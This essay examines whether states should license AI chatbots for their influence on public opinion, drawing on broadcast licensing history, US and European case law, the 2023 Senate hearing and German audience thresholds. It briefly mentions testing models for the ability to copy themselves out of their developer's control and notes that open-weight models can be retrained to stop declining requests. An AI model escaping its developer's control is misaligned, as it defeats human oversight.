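# Licensing AI Systems by Their Capacity to Shape Public Opinion

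## What it means to license AI for its influence on opinion

A licence is official permission to do something that would be illegal without it. Governments usually grant licences for a fixed term and with conditions, and they can refuse or revoke them. Drivers, pubs, nuclear power plants, and radio and television stations all need licences. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has licensed broadcasters since 1934, but newspapers do not need a licence.

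People now ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT political questions, and experiments have found that talking with one can change a person's view on a political issue. A few companies run the chatbots that most people use. This raises the question of whether the state should license such systems for their effect on opinion, much as it licenses broadcasters.

### How a licence differs from other controls

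In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, traces licensing back to medieval England. One of his examples is the Ale Houses Act of 1552, which Parliament passed to curb "abuses and disorders" by requiring pubs to hold licences. A pub licence stops anyone without one from running a pub, and makes the landlord answerable for what happens inside. Licence holders prize the exclusion, but Wheeler thinks the duties matter far more to the public.

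Governments have several milder tools that people often also call licensing. Under registration, the authority collects details but has little or no power to refuse, as when a registrar records a birth. Certification tests a product against a published standard, and any maker whose product passes may sell it. Wheeler's example is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that had to meet FCC criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal. Notification means telling the authorities in advance. The organisers of a protest march in England, for example, normally give the police six days' written notice and can go ahead without a reply.

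Liability lets a company make a product without prior permission but requires it to pay if the product hurts someone, whereas licensing requires permission first. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records a US Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Senator Lindsey Graham gave an example of each. If a ladder fails, the buyer can sue the company that made it, but nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license.

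Licensing differs most from requiring notice when the authority does nothing. A would-be landlord who hears nothing from the licensing office cannot open a pub, but marchers who have given notice can go ahead without a reply. By that test, the European Union does not license ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the EU added it to a list of digital services that face greater legal scrutiny, making it the first AI chatbot on the list, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). OpenAI took on stricter safety rules, but it did not have to close the service and wait for permission.

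### The five parts of a licensing system

A working system needs a ground, a trigger, conditions, a procedure for renewal and a sanction.

The ground for a license is the state's reason for requiring permission. For American broadcasters, it was mainly that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Chatbots do not use up frequencies, so licensing them would need a different ground. The most plausible is that a handful of firms can shift the views of a large population in conversations nobody else sees.

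The trigger is the fact about a system or service that makes a licence mandatory. For a chatbot, this could be its number of users, its score on a test of persuasive ability, or both combined.

Conditions are what the holder must do in return for the licence. A chatbot company might have to publish how it trains its model to answer political questions and let outside researchers test the result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to proposing such a condition at the 2023 U.S. Senate hearing. He favoured requirements on how companies set the values of these systems and on how the systems answer questions "that can cause influence" (*Senate Hearing 118-037*).

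At renewal, the holder has to show that it still deserves the licence. A chatbot company might face a new test every few years, or whenever it changes the model, since a new model can behave quite differently from the old one under the same brand name. If the holder breaks the conditions, the agency can impose sanctions ranging from a fine to withdrawal of the licence. Withdrawal would be a heavy penalty for a fault in a chatbot's political answers, because it would switch off a service that people also use for work, study and medical questions.

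### Four meanings of influence

Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is covert persuasion that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. A law about "AI that influences opinion" could cover either. It could also be based on any of four different facts about a system, which debates on the subject tend to confuse.

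Ability is how well a model persuades when it tries. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is evidence of ability, and so is OpenAI's rating of its model GPT-4o as a medium risk for political persuasion through text. Willingness is separate, because a model that can write superb propaganda may decline if its developer trained it to. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), which reports the GPT-4o rating, also notes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tries to stop people from using its systems to produce persuasive content for harmful purposes. Willingness is easier to change than ability. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can train it to stop declining.

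Reach is how many people use or receive a service. It is a property of the service, not the model, since the same model can run behind both a product with a vast audience and a hobbyist's app. The last of the four is actual influence, meaning how far opinion in a population differs from what it would have been without the system. A licence would exist to control this influence, which is the hardest of the four to observe. Despite its title, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) calls for further research on whether the design choices behind these models can affect people's opinions or votes.

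Licensing triggers based on persuasive ability and on reach would catch different models. A highly persuasive model with no users changes nobody's mind, but a trigger based on ability would still catch it. The same trigger would miss a mildly slanted model that answers everyday questions for tens of millions of people, even though that model might shift average national opinion without any attempt to persuade. A trigger based on reach would catch the slanted model and miss the persuasive one.

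The slanted model also does not fit neatly within the definition of persuasion, which requires an attempt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, told the senators that chatbots might manipulate people "maybe not even intentionally", because their answers carry the leanings of their training text. That would be influence without persuasion under the definitions used here, so a statute that regulated only persuasion would not cover it.

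Rules against manipulation have a different gap. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain systems that manipulate people's decisions or exploit their vulnerabilities, though *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* points to continuing disagreement over what counts as a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, has called for a ban on AI systems that use people's verbal and emotional reactions in real time to persuade them. Both measures restrict conduct, and neither would require a licence. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI systems appear to win because they deliver a great deal of information quickly in each conversation. If that is right, and the information is true, much of AI's persuasive power comes from the sheer amount of open argument it provides, which a ban on manipulation would not cover. A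 licence for persuasive power would cover it, but the agency would then be limiting the information and argument that people normally want from a conversation about politics.

### The calls for AI licences in 2023

The idea of licensing AI entered American politics on 16 May 2023, when Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In his opening statement, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman first proposed a federal body that would license every project beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

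Altman wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a term people in the field use for systems that match humans across most kinds of mental work. Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether he pictured something like the FCC, and pointed out that a rule on labelling AI-generated images would not need a whole licensing scheme. Altman agreed that the models of the time did not call for one.

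The other two witnesses favored different approaches. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and granted only that some systems might "potentially" need a licence. Marcus preferred the approach of the Food and Drug Administration, in which a company must argue that the benefits outweigh the harms before it gets approval. He was concerned more with reach than with ability, and said that somebody has to look at something first if a company is about to introduce it to a hundred million people.

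Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that the capacity of AI models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, but the remedies he offered in that exchange were disclosure, company policies and public education. He linked persuasion to licensing only when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to define which systems would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, but he would prefer one based on capabilities. When Ossoff asked which capabilities, Altman tried to put off the question, then, "in the spirit of just opining", gave two examples: a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs", and a model that could help create new biological agents.

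When Altman made the best-known call for AI licensing, he included persuasion as a trigger in an unprepared answer. Five weeks later, in a written answer to the senators, he supported licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models" without mentioning persuasion (Altman, 2023, *Questions for the Record*). He compared this with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and left open how to define the models it would cover.

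Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing, published their own plan on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023). The one-page statement of principles, from Blumenthal's office, proposes an independent body to oversee companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The criteria for oversight do not include influence on opinion. The plan lists election interference separately, among the harms that Congress should prohibit directly.

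The page is also incomplete as a licensing system. It sets conditions on risk management, testing before release, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. But the senators wrote that companies should "register" with the new body, and they gave no licence term, renewal procedure or power to withdraw a licence. Altman's spoken version was brief, but it included the power to withdraw a licence.

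The newest American bill of this kind would also license AI by its general capability. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary would define "advanced" and revise the definition as the technology improves.

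Few proposals in democracies make influence on opinion itself the trigger for licensing. The nearest is Australian. The Strategist's *Democracies must regulate digital agents of influence* suggests treating applications that shape public opinion like media providers and restricting any that cannot show their independence from government. The proposal is aimed at Beijing and Moscow, and an independent American company with a very persuasive chatbot would presumably pass. China does ask companies to clear AI services because those services can shape opinion.

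### Arguments for and against

The case for a licence starts with the small number of suppliers. Marcus warned the senators of a "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies influence what people believe through systems whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* adds a reason why ordinary political competition might not fix this. If both sides in a campaign can use the best persuasive AI on equal terms, neither gains an advantage over the other, but both depend on the company that builds and controls it, and power shifts to that company.

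Chatbot conversations are also private. Opponents can see and answer a television advertisement, and reporters can check it, but a chatbot's reply goes to one person, and the next person gets different words. Any harm from a slight bias across millions of conversations would be so widely spread that no voter would have a loss to take to court, as a buyer injured by a broken ladder does, and courts very rarely order an election to be held again.

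Audits and compulsory disclosure could deal with concentration and secrecy without a licence, while the service stays available. Only the difficulty of repairing any damage is a reason to require permission in advance, and the strength of that reason depends on how large the effects on opinion are outside the laboratory.

The main argument against a licence is that the state would choose who may persuade. Officials could refuse to license services that citizens use to discuss those same officials. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objected to a New York bill that would have let the state punish speech it deemed false. FIRE argued that the First Amendment bars the government from regulating chatbot speech it considers misleading or harmful. Licensing would go further than the bill, because it can stop speech before anyone hears it.

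Vague criteria would make this worse. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) counts setting precise licensing criteria among the chief problems for any AI agency, and expects the agency to have to revise its rules often as the technology changes. Frequent revision may be sensible when the test is whether a model can help build a weapon, but when the test is whether a model is too persuasive, each revision is an opportunity to favour somebody. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) lists licensing among the tools others have proposed against harmful chatbot content, and asks whether such tools are necessary at all.

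Wheeler's objections are more practical. He suspects that large AI firms want licences as protection from competitors, and he doubts that licensing could be enforced. The FCC once shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy, because capable models are free to download. This problem is more serious for a licence based on ability than for one based on reach. A pirate chatbot has few users, but a propagandist needs only a capable model and a supply of fake accounts.

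An agency could try to stay out of politics by requiring licenses based only on a system's reach and imposing only disclosure duties on license holders. Compulsory registration, backed by fines, could then do almost everything the license does, without giving the agency the power to silence anyone.

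## Why broadcasters needed a licence and newspapers did not

Congress first required radio stations to hold a federal licence in 1912, out of concern for safety at sea (Essential Scholars, 2023, chapter on Ronald Coase). The Department of Commerce issued the licences, but they gave it little control over stations. Justice Byron White recounted the history in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the leading US Supreme Court decision on broadcast licensing. One court held in 1923 that the Secretary of Commerce could assign a frequency but could not turn an applicant away. Another held in 1926 that he could not penalise the Zenith Radio Corporation for using a frequency he had not authorised. The secretary, Herbert Hoover, asked the industry to regulate itself, but most stations ignored him and drowned out one another's signals.

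The Radio Act of 1927 turned this formality into a real licence. It created the Federal Radio Commission, which could refuse applicants and had to judge them by the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Navy had wanted to run radio as a government monopoly. Representative Wallace White, a sponsor of the bill, told Congress that the bill repudiated the old idea that "anyone who will may transmit". The Communications Act of 1934 passed the commission's powers to the FCC, but section 326 forbade the FCC to interfere with free speech by radio.

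### Scarcity

The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *NBC v. United States* (1943). The FCC had limited the control that national networks held over local stations, partly so that stations would keep time free for local programmes. The networks argued that the commission was only a traffic officer for the airwaves, and that it violated the First Amendment by threatening stations' licences over their network contracts. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered that radio, unlike other means of expression, is not open to everyone who wants to use it, so refusing a licence in the public interest was "not a denial of free speech". But he noted that Congress had not authorised the FCC to choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views, and wrote that the issue would be "wholly different" if it had. A licence that depended on how a chatbot moves political opinion would come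 close to the situation Frankfurter excluded from the ruling.

*Red Lion* extended the reasoning from who may broadcast to what broadcasters must air. In November 1964 a small Pennsylvania station carried a 15-minute talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a book critical of Senator Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time under the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover public issues and present each side.

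The US Supreme Court upheld the order. White reasoned that if 100 people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, all 100 may have the same right to a licence, but 90 of them have to stay silent or nobody will hear anything. So nobody has a constitutional right to be one of the ten, and since the government keeps the other 90 off the air for the ten's benefit, it may ask the ten to act as trustees for everyone else. White concluded that the rights of viewers and listeners outrank those of broadcasters. The industry warned that stations would avoid controversy if every attack obliged them to give away airtime, but he called that danger "at best speculative".

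Five years later the same court rejected almost the same rule for newspapers. A Florida law gave any candidate whom a newspaper attacked the right to a free reply in its pages. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, invoked it against the *Miami Herald*. His side argued that newspaper chains and one-paper towns had left the power to shape public opinion in a few hands. Chief Justice Warren Burger set out that argument at length in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), but the Court unanimously struck down the law. In an opinion that does not mention *Red Lion*, Burger reasoned that editors facing a forced reply might well avoid controversy, the danger White had dismissed, and that the government may not make editors' decisions for them.

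In 1974, starting a big-city newspaper was in practice about as hard as getting a television licence, but for a different reason. The government had forbidden Cook to set up a transmitter on the station's frequency, whereas Tornillo was legally free to buy a press. American law accepts scarcity as a ground for licensing when the state must exclude some speakers for any to be heard, but not when the only shortage is the ordinary one of money, readers and equipment.

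On that understanding, chatbots fail the test. A few companies own most of the computing power and have most of the users, but one company's chatbot does not interfere with another's answers. Refusing a licence to an eleventh radio station kept the other ten audible, whereas refusing one to a chatbot would not make any other chatbot easier to hear, so a licensing agency would only reduce speech. The complaint about concentration is serious, but Tornillo's lawyers made it about newspapers and lost.

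One decision in between, *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), helps the advocates of regulation a little. It concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Most towns had one cable company, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Red Lion* because cable has no interference problem, and it held that a failure in the market for speech does not by itself lower the level of protection. The Court accepted that a cable company's control of the wire into the home gave the government a reason to act, and in 1997 it upheld the law five to four. A chatbot company has much less control, since a user can open a rival in another browser tab. An assistant built into a phone and hard to replace would be a closer match. Even so, *Turner* supports a duty to carry other people's speech, and the cable companies needed no approval for their own programmes.

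### Coase's objection to the scarcity rationale

Ronald Coase argued in his 1959 article *The Federal Communications Commission* that the scarcity rationale was a mistake even for radio. He started from the observation that almost everything people use is scarce, in that they want more of it than exists. Land, labour and newsprint are all scarce, but their owners sell them to whoever will pay most, and no federal commission allocates them to the applicants who will use them best.

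On his account, the chaos of the 1920s arose instead because nobody owned a frequency, so nobody could keep anyone else off it. A field that anyone could plough, build on or graze would be in the same state, and the usual remedy is to establish who owns it. If the law defined rights to transmit on a frequency in a given area, and let people sell them, a station that suffered from a neighbour's signal could pay the neighbour to change it, or the neighbour could pay to carry on. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) write in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that the government limited conflicts by restricting how people used frequencies, while property owners do so through prices. Scarcity therefore shows that somebody has to ration frequencies, but not that officials should ration them by the quality of the programmes.

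A law student named Leo Herzel published an earlier version of the idea in 1951, and Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, attacked it. Smythe thought it absurd that police forces and power companies should have to bid against entertainers for the airwaves. Coase replied that they already did so for land, staff and equipment. But he accepted that general regulation might work better than property rights where a signal interferes with a great many people at once, because private bargains then become expensive to arrange.

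The reply that matters most for public opinion appears in *Red Lion*, though White was not writing about Coase. Without duties on licence holders, he argued, station owners could make time available "only to the highest bidders" and air only their own views. In a market, a frequency goes to the owner who can make the most money from it. In commercial broadcasting most of that money comes from advertisers, so the price reflects what an audience is worth to them, which may be a poor guide to what citizens need to hear before an election. This is a good reason to doubt that a market in frequencies would produce balanced political coverage. But as a defence of licensing it has little to do with scarcity, because it applies equally well to newspapers.

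Coase won the economic argument slowly. The FCC held its first auction of frequencies in July 1994, and since 1997 Congress has required auctions for most new commercial broadcasting licences. A winning bidder still has to serve the public interest. Judges had also grown sceptical of the scarcity argument. Robert Bork, then on the federal appeals court in Washington, repeated Coase's point in 1986: "All economic goods are scarce, not least the newsprint, ink, delivery trucks". Justice Clarence Thomas questioned *Red Lion* in 2009. The Supreme Court has never overruled it, so it still governs broadcasters, and a federal appeals court applied it to satellite television in 1996. But the Supreme Court has declined to extend it to cable or the internet.

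By Coase's argument, the shortage of advanced chips does not justify licensing AI systems. Companies buy chips, electricity and land in markets, at high prices, and those who cannot pay go without. If a few buyers gain too much control over the supply, the state can use competition law.

### Pervasiveness

American courts have accepted one other reason for treating broadcasting differently. A New York radio station played the comedian George Carlin's monologue "Filthy Words" at about 2 p.m. one day in October 1973. A man who heard it in his car with his young son complained, and the FCC placed a warning on the station's licence file. The Supreme Court upheld the commission by five votes to four in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that broadcasting had "a uniquely pervasive presence in the lives of all Americans", reached people at home before any warning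 could help them, and was easy for small children to hear.

Stevens also wrote the opinion in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which declined to extend this reasoning to the internet. The Court struck down the parts of a 1996 law that made it a crime to send or display indecent material to minors online. Stevens found that the internet had none of the features that had justified special rules for broadcasting. Users rarely came across material by accident, because reaching it took a series of steps. The internet also had no shortage of room for speakers and no history of government supervision.

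A person who opens ChatGPT and types a question has taken those steps. The comparison gets weaker where AI-written answers appear unrequested above search results, or where a child talks to a companion chatbot for hours a day. But even if a court called chatbots pervasive, *Pacifica* would support only rules about children and indecent material, and perhaps compulsory age checks. Stevens wrote that offence at a speaker's opinion is a reason to protect the speech, so *Pacifica* doesn't support a licence concerned with political views.

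### Influence as a ground in Europe

European law comes much closer to what a persuasion licence would need. In its first broadcasting judgment, in 1961, the German Federal Constitutional Court started from scarcity, as the Americans had, reasoning that broadcasting needed a special legal order because frequencies were scarce and programmes were expensive. In 1981, when private television was coming, it held that legislation would still be needed even if the shortage ended. The court reasoned that a free market might not produce a fair range of opinion and that a mistake in such an influential medium would be hard to undo, so lawmakers had to set rules in advance, including a procedure for admitting private broadcasters.

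Later judgments explain the special treatment by three qualities of broadcasting: breadth of effect, topicality and suggestive power (*Breitenwirkung, Aktualität und Suggestivkraft*). Broadcasting reaches and can influence large parts of the population. It can deliver material quickly, even as events happen, and its combination of speech, sound and moving pictures makes what people see and hear seem authentic. In a 2018 judgment on the household charge that funds public broadcasters, the court held that the internet had made the concern more pressing, citing the concentration of online platforms and algorithms that show people more content that matches what they already think.

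A popular chatbot has great breadth if measured by its number of users. Unlike television viewers, each user gets different content, though a slant in the model can run through all the conversations. A chatbot that searches the web is topical. Suggestive power is harder to judge, because the German court had pictures and sound in mind and most chatbot conversations are text. But a chatbot can answer a user's particular doubts, which no television programme can do. If that persuades people better than film does, the reasoning behind the test would cover chatbots even though its wording might not.

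The Interstate Media Treaty of 2020, the agreement among the German states that governs broadcasting licences, defines broadcasting as moving images or sound that a provider sends out on a schedule for everyone to receive at the same time. A chatbot has no schedule, so lawmakers would have to write a new category for it. They have already used audience share to measure influence for licensing purposes, by limiting the share a single television group may control.

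The European Convention on Human Rights gives states more room to license media than the First Amendment does. Article 10 protects freedom of expression but adds that it does not stop states from requiring "the licensing of broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". The list does not include newspapers or chatbots. The European Court of Human Rights has read this sentence narrowly. In *Informationsverein Lentia v. Austria* (1993), it accepted that a state may consider a station's aims and likely audience when granting a licence, but held that any refusal must still be necessary in a democratic society. Austria's public broadcasting monopoly failed that test because, after technical progress, a scarcity of frequencies could no longer justify it. A chatbot licence would have to meet the same test without the support of the licensing sentence.

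In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, partly because of broadcasting's influence. An animal rights group had challenged the ban after the body that cleared advertisements rejected its commercial, which showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage. The group was not a political party or trying to win an election, and it argued that a total ban went too far. The court ruled against it by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted Britain's fear that wealthy groups could buy airtime on the most powerful medium and distort public debate, and it gave weight to the group's freedom to advertise in newspapers and online.

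The majority in the judgment thought that the internet and social media had less impact than broadcasting, because people choose what to look at there and do not all see it together. It said it had no evidence of a sufficiently serious shift in influence from broadcasting to the new media. Chatbots may have made that comparison out of date, but a government that wanted to extend broadcast-style rules to AI would have to bring evidence of such a shift. It would have little margin, because the leading case was decided by a majority of one. The judgment also concerned a ban on one kind of paid message, and the court did not approve a system in which officials decide who may offer political argument at all.

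### Influence under American law

The Supreme Court rejected the British and German approach in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). After Watergate, Congress had capped what candidates and independent groups could spend on election campaigns, partly to stop the rich from drowning out everyone else. The Court struck down the spending caps, calling the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to raise the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, it struck down a ban on corporate spending in referendums. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the possibility of such advocacy persuading voters was "hardly a reason to suppress it".

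That sentence nearly rules out an American licence based on persuasive power alone. Powell left open a possible exception where evidence shows that corporate advocacy threatens to overwhelm the democratic process, and a government lawyer would certainly invoke it. But the Court has since moved further from that exception. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Florida and Texas had tried to stop social media companies from removing users' political posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a state may not interfere with private speech to improve the ideological balance of the debate.

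A case about TikTok came closest to testing whether hidden influence changes the answer. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government argued that China could collect data on some 170 million Americans and could covertly alter what they saw. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law because of the data collection and did not rely on the argument about covert influence. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that choice, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'." Since the Court did not rely on the threat of covert influence by a foreign adversary, it seems unlikely to uphold a law on the ground that an American company could influence people through open argument.

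### Permission before speech

England licensed printing until 1695. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, printers had to submit texts to an official before publication. The Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, held a monopoly and helped to enforce it. The House of Commons let the Act expire, and its stated objections were largely practical, concerning the guild's monopoly, harm to trade and the searching of houses. Freedom from licensing later became a principle, and by the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press as the absence of restraints before publication, though he accepted that courts could punish printers afterwards.

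When the law punishes speech afterwards, the public has already heard it and a prosecutor must prove a case. Under a licensing system, an official can suppress speech just by delaying the licence.

The Supreme Court made the rule part of American constitutional law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, a scurrilous and antisemitic Minneapolis weekly, had accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A state court shut it down as a public nuisance under a law that would have let Near publish again only if he convinced a judge that the new paper was fit to print. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, called this the essence of censorship. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for exceptional cases, such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

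Films had less protection than newspapers. Many states required exhibitors to submit them to a board of censors, and the Supreme Court allowed this for decades. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema manager showed a film without submitting it, although the state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction and set conditions for film censorship. A censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and carry the burden of proof, any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide quickly.

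*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) concerned an Ohio mayor's discretion over permits for newspaper vending boxes on public pavements. He could approve or refuse them and add any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit, and the Court allowed the challenge. Justice William Brennan explained that a publisher who knows the mayor can refuse for any reason will censor itself, and no court will ever see the evidence. Brennan thought the one-year permits made this worse, because at each renewal the mayor could judge the paper by what it had already published.

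Broadcast licensing would struggle to pass either test. The public-interest standard is at least as loose as "necessary and reasonable", and stations must renew their licences. Courts accept broadcast licensing because the government has to allocate frequencies somehow. That reason doesn't apply to chatbots, so a chatbot licence would face the ordinary rules.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a carefully drafted licensing scheme for dangerous models in general could survive a First Amendment challenge. It distinguishes classic prior restraints from administrative ones. A classic restraint, such as classifying AI research, is presumptively unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A licence to release a model is an administrative restraint, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow it if it comes with proper procedural safeguards,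 even if the First Amendment protects what models write. Their argument is plausible for the risks they address, misaligned superintelligent systems and catastrophic misuse, because a court can ask whether a model helps people make a weapon.

*Freedman*'s safeguards work less well for persuasion than for obscenity. They get a film quickly before a judge who can decide whether it is obscene, and the state may ban obscenity. An accurate and effective argument for lower taxes falls into no category the state may ban. A judge reviewing a licence refusal could confirm that the model persuades people very well, but that would not show that the speech was unlawful.

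A licence based only on reach would still face the problem if the government's reason for it was chatbots' effect on opinion. The Supreme Court has allowed permits on neutral grounds, such as for large gatherings in parks, without all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, but judges also look at why a government wants the permit. A city may want one because crowds trample the grass and block the paths. A government that licenses chatbots because of their effect on opinion is worried about what readers will think, and the Court held in *Boos v. Barry* (1988) that a rule aimed at an audience's reaction to speech counts as a rule about its content. A user threshold would need a different and genuine purpose, such as security or consumer protection.

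### Whether AI output counts as speech

All of these protections assume that a chatbot's words are speech in the constitutional sense. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway was the first federal judge to address directly whether a chatbot's output is speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning.

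Two courts have ruled in defamation suits over AI output without having to decide whether such output is speech in general. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) explains that the judge applied the usual constitutional rules on defaming public figures, as if a person had published the text. In July 2026 another court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

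In two newer cases, courts have left state laws in force during litigation without deciding the question. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law but did not decide the First Amendment claim (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He found no sign of urgent harm, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). In February, a federal appeals court rejected a state legislator's attempt to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, also because of delay (Bloomberg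 Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

In a political case that did reach the merits, a court in 2025 blocked much of a California law on First Amendment grounds. The law restricted materially deceptive election content, including AI-generated images of candidates. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota's nudity law would be easier to defend because California had targeted political speech. A licence for political persuasion would also target political speech, and it would cover true statements, which California's law did not.

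The reasoning in a contrary ruling on social media feeds fits chatbots badly. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. He held that a feed built from a user's own behaviour is "a mirror" of that user's interests and does not express the platform's views, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports. The case is on appeal. Unlike a feed, which passes on what other people have written, a chatbot writes the answer itself, after its developer has trained it in how to handle subjects such as abortion or immigration. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the harder question of whether a company is still expressing anything when it leaves the judgement to an AI.

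Lawyers who favour protecting AI output increasingly avoid arguing about the machine's own rights. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) relies instead on the reader's right to receive ideas, even from sources that have no rights of their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans tell the post office if they wanted foreign communist propaganda, although the foreign governments that sent it had doubtful constitutional claims. If AI output had no protection, Barthold warns, officials could dictate what a model says about Gaza or slavery. In *Red Lion*, the government used listeners' rights for the opposite purpose, to justify its control over broadcasters. Justice White could accept that argument because the government was making room for voices that the shortage of frequencies would otherwise have shut out, whereas refusing a chatbot a licence would leave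 users with one source fewer.

Privacy advocates are more cautious. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive, but a lot of it is not. She still saw the greatest danger in officials who want to control which viewpoints people meet. A persuasion licence would give those officials the means to do so.

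Dobson Santiago suggests that courts might apply the First Amendment to output that communicates ideas to a person, but not to the functional design of the product, such as a missing age check. He admits that the two can merge, as when a companion chatbot keeps a lonely teenager talking by what it says to him. On this view, the state could probably require a chatbot to verify users' ages or identify itself as a machine, but a cap on how far its arguments may move people's views would restrict protected output, because the cap would measure the arguments themselves.

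## Audience size as the trigger for a licence

German broadcasting law uses a low audience threshold to decide whether a service needs a licence at all, and a much higher one to decide when a company has so much power over opinion (*Meinungsmacht*) that it may not have another licence. Regulators who tried to extend the higher threshold to newspapers and websites had to decide how many readers to count as equal to one viewer. Licensing chatbots by their influence would raise the same problem.

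### The German thresholds

Under the Interstate Media Treaty, private broadcasters need a licence from a state media authority. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 54 Zulassungsfreie Rundfunkprogramme* exempts programmes that have only minor significance for the forming of individual and public opinion. It also exempts programmes that average fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users over six months, or are forecast to. Land Schleswig-Holstein (2019) explained that the aim was to spare people who stream on YouTube or run small web radio stations from needing a licence.

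Regulators must use judgement to apply the first exemption, but they need only count users to apply the second. Their criteria for the first, printed in GV. NRW. (2021), include how far journalists and editors shape the programme, what subjects it covers, how much users can interact with it, and how often it airs. A chatbot would score very high on interaction and perhaps zero on journalism. For the second exemption, if each user of a chatbot spent ten minutes a day on it, it would need about 2.9 million daily users to average 20,000 at any moment.

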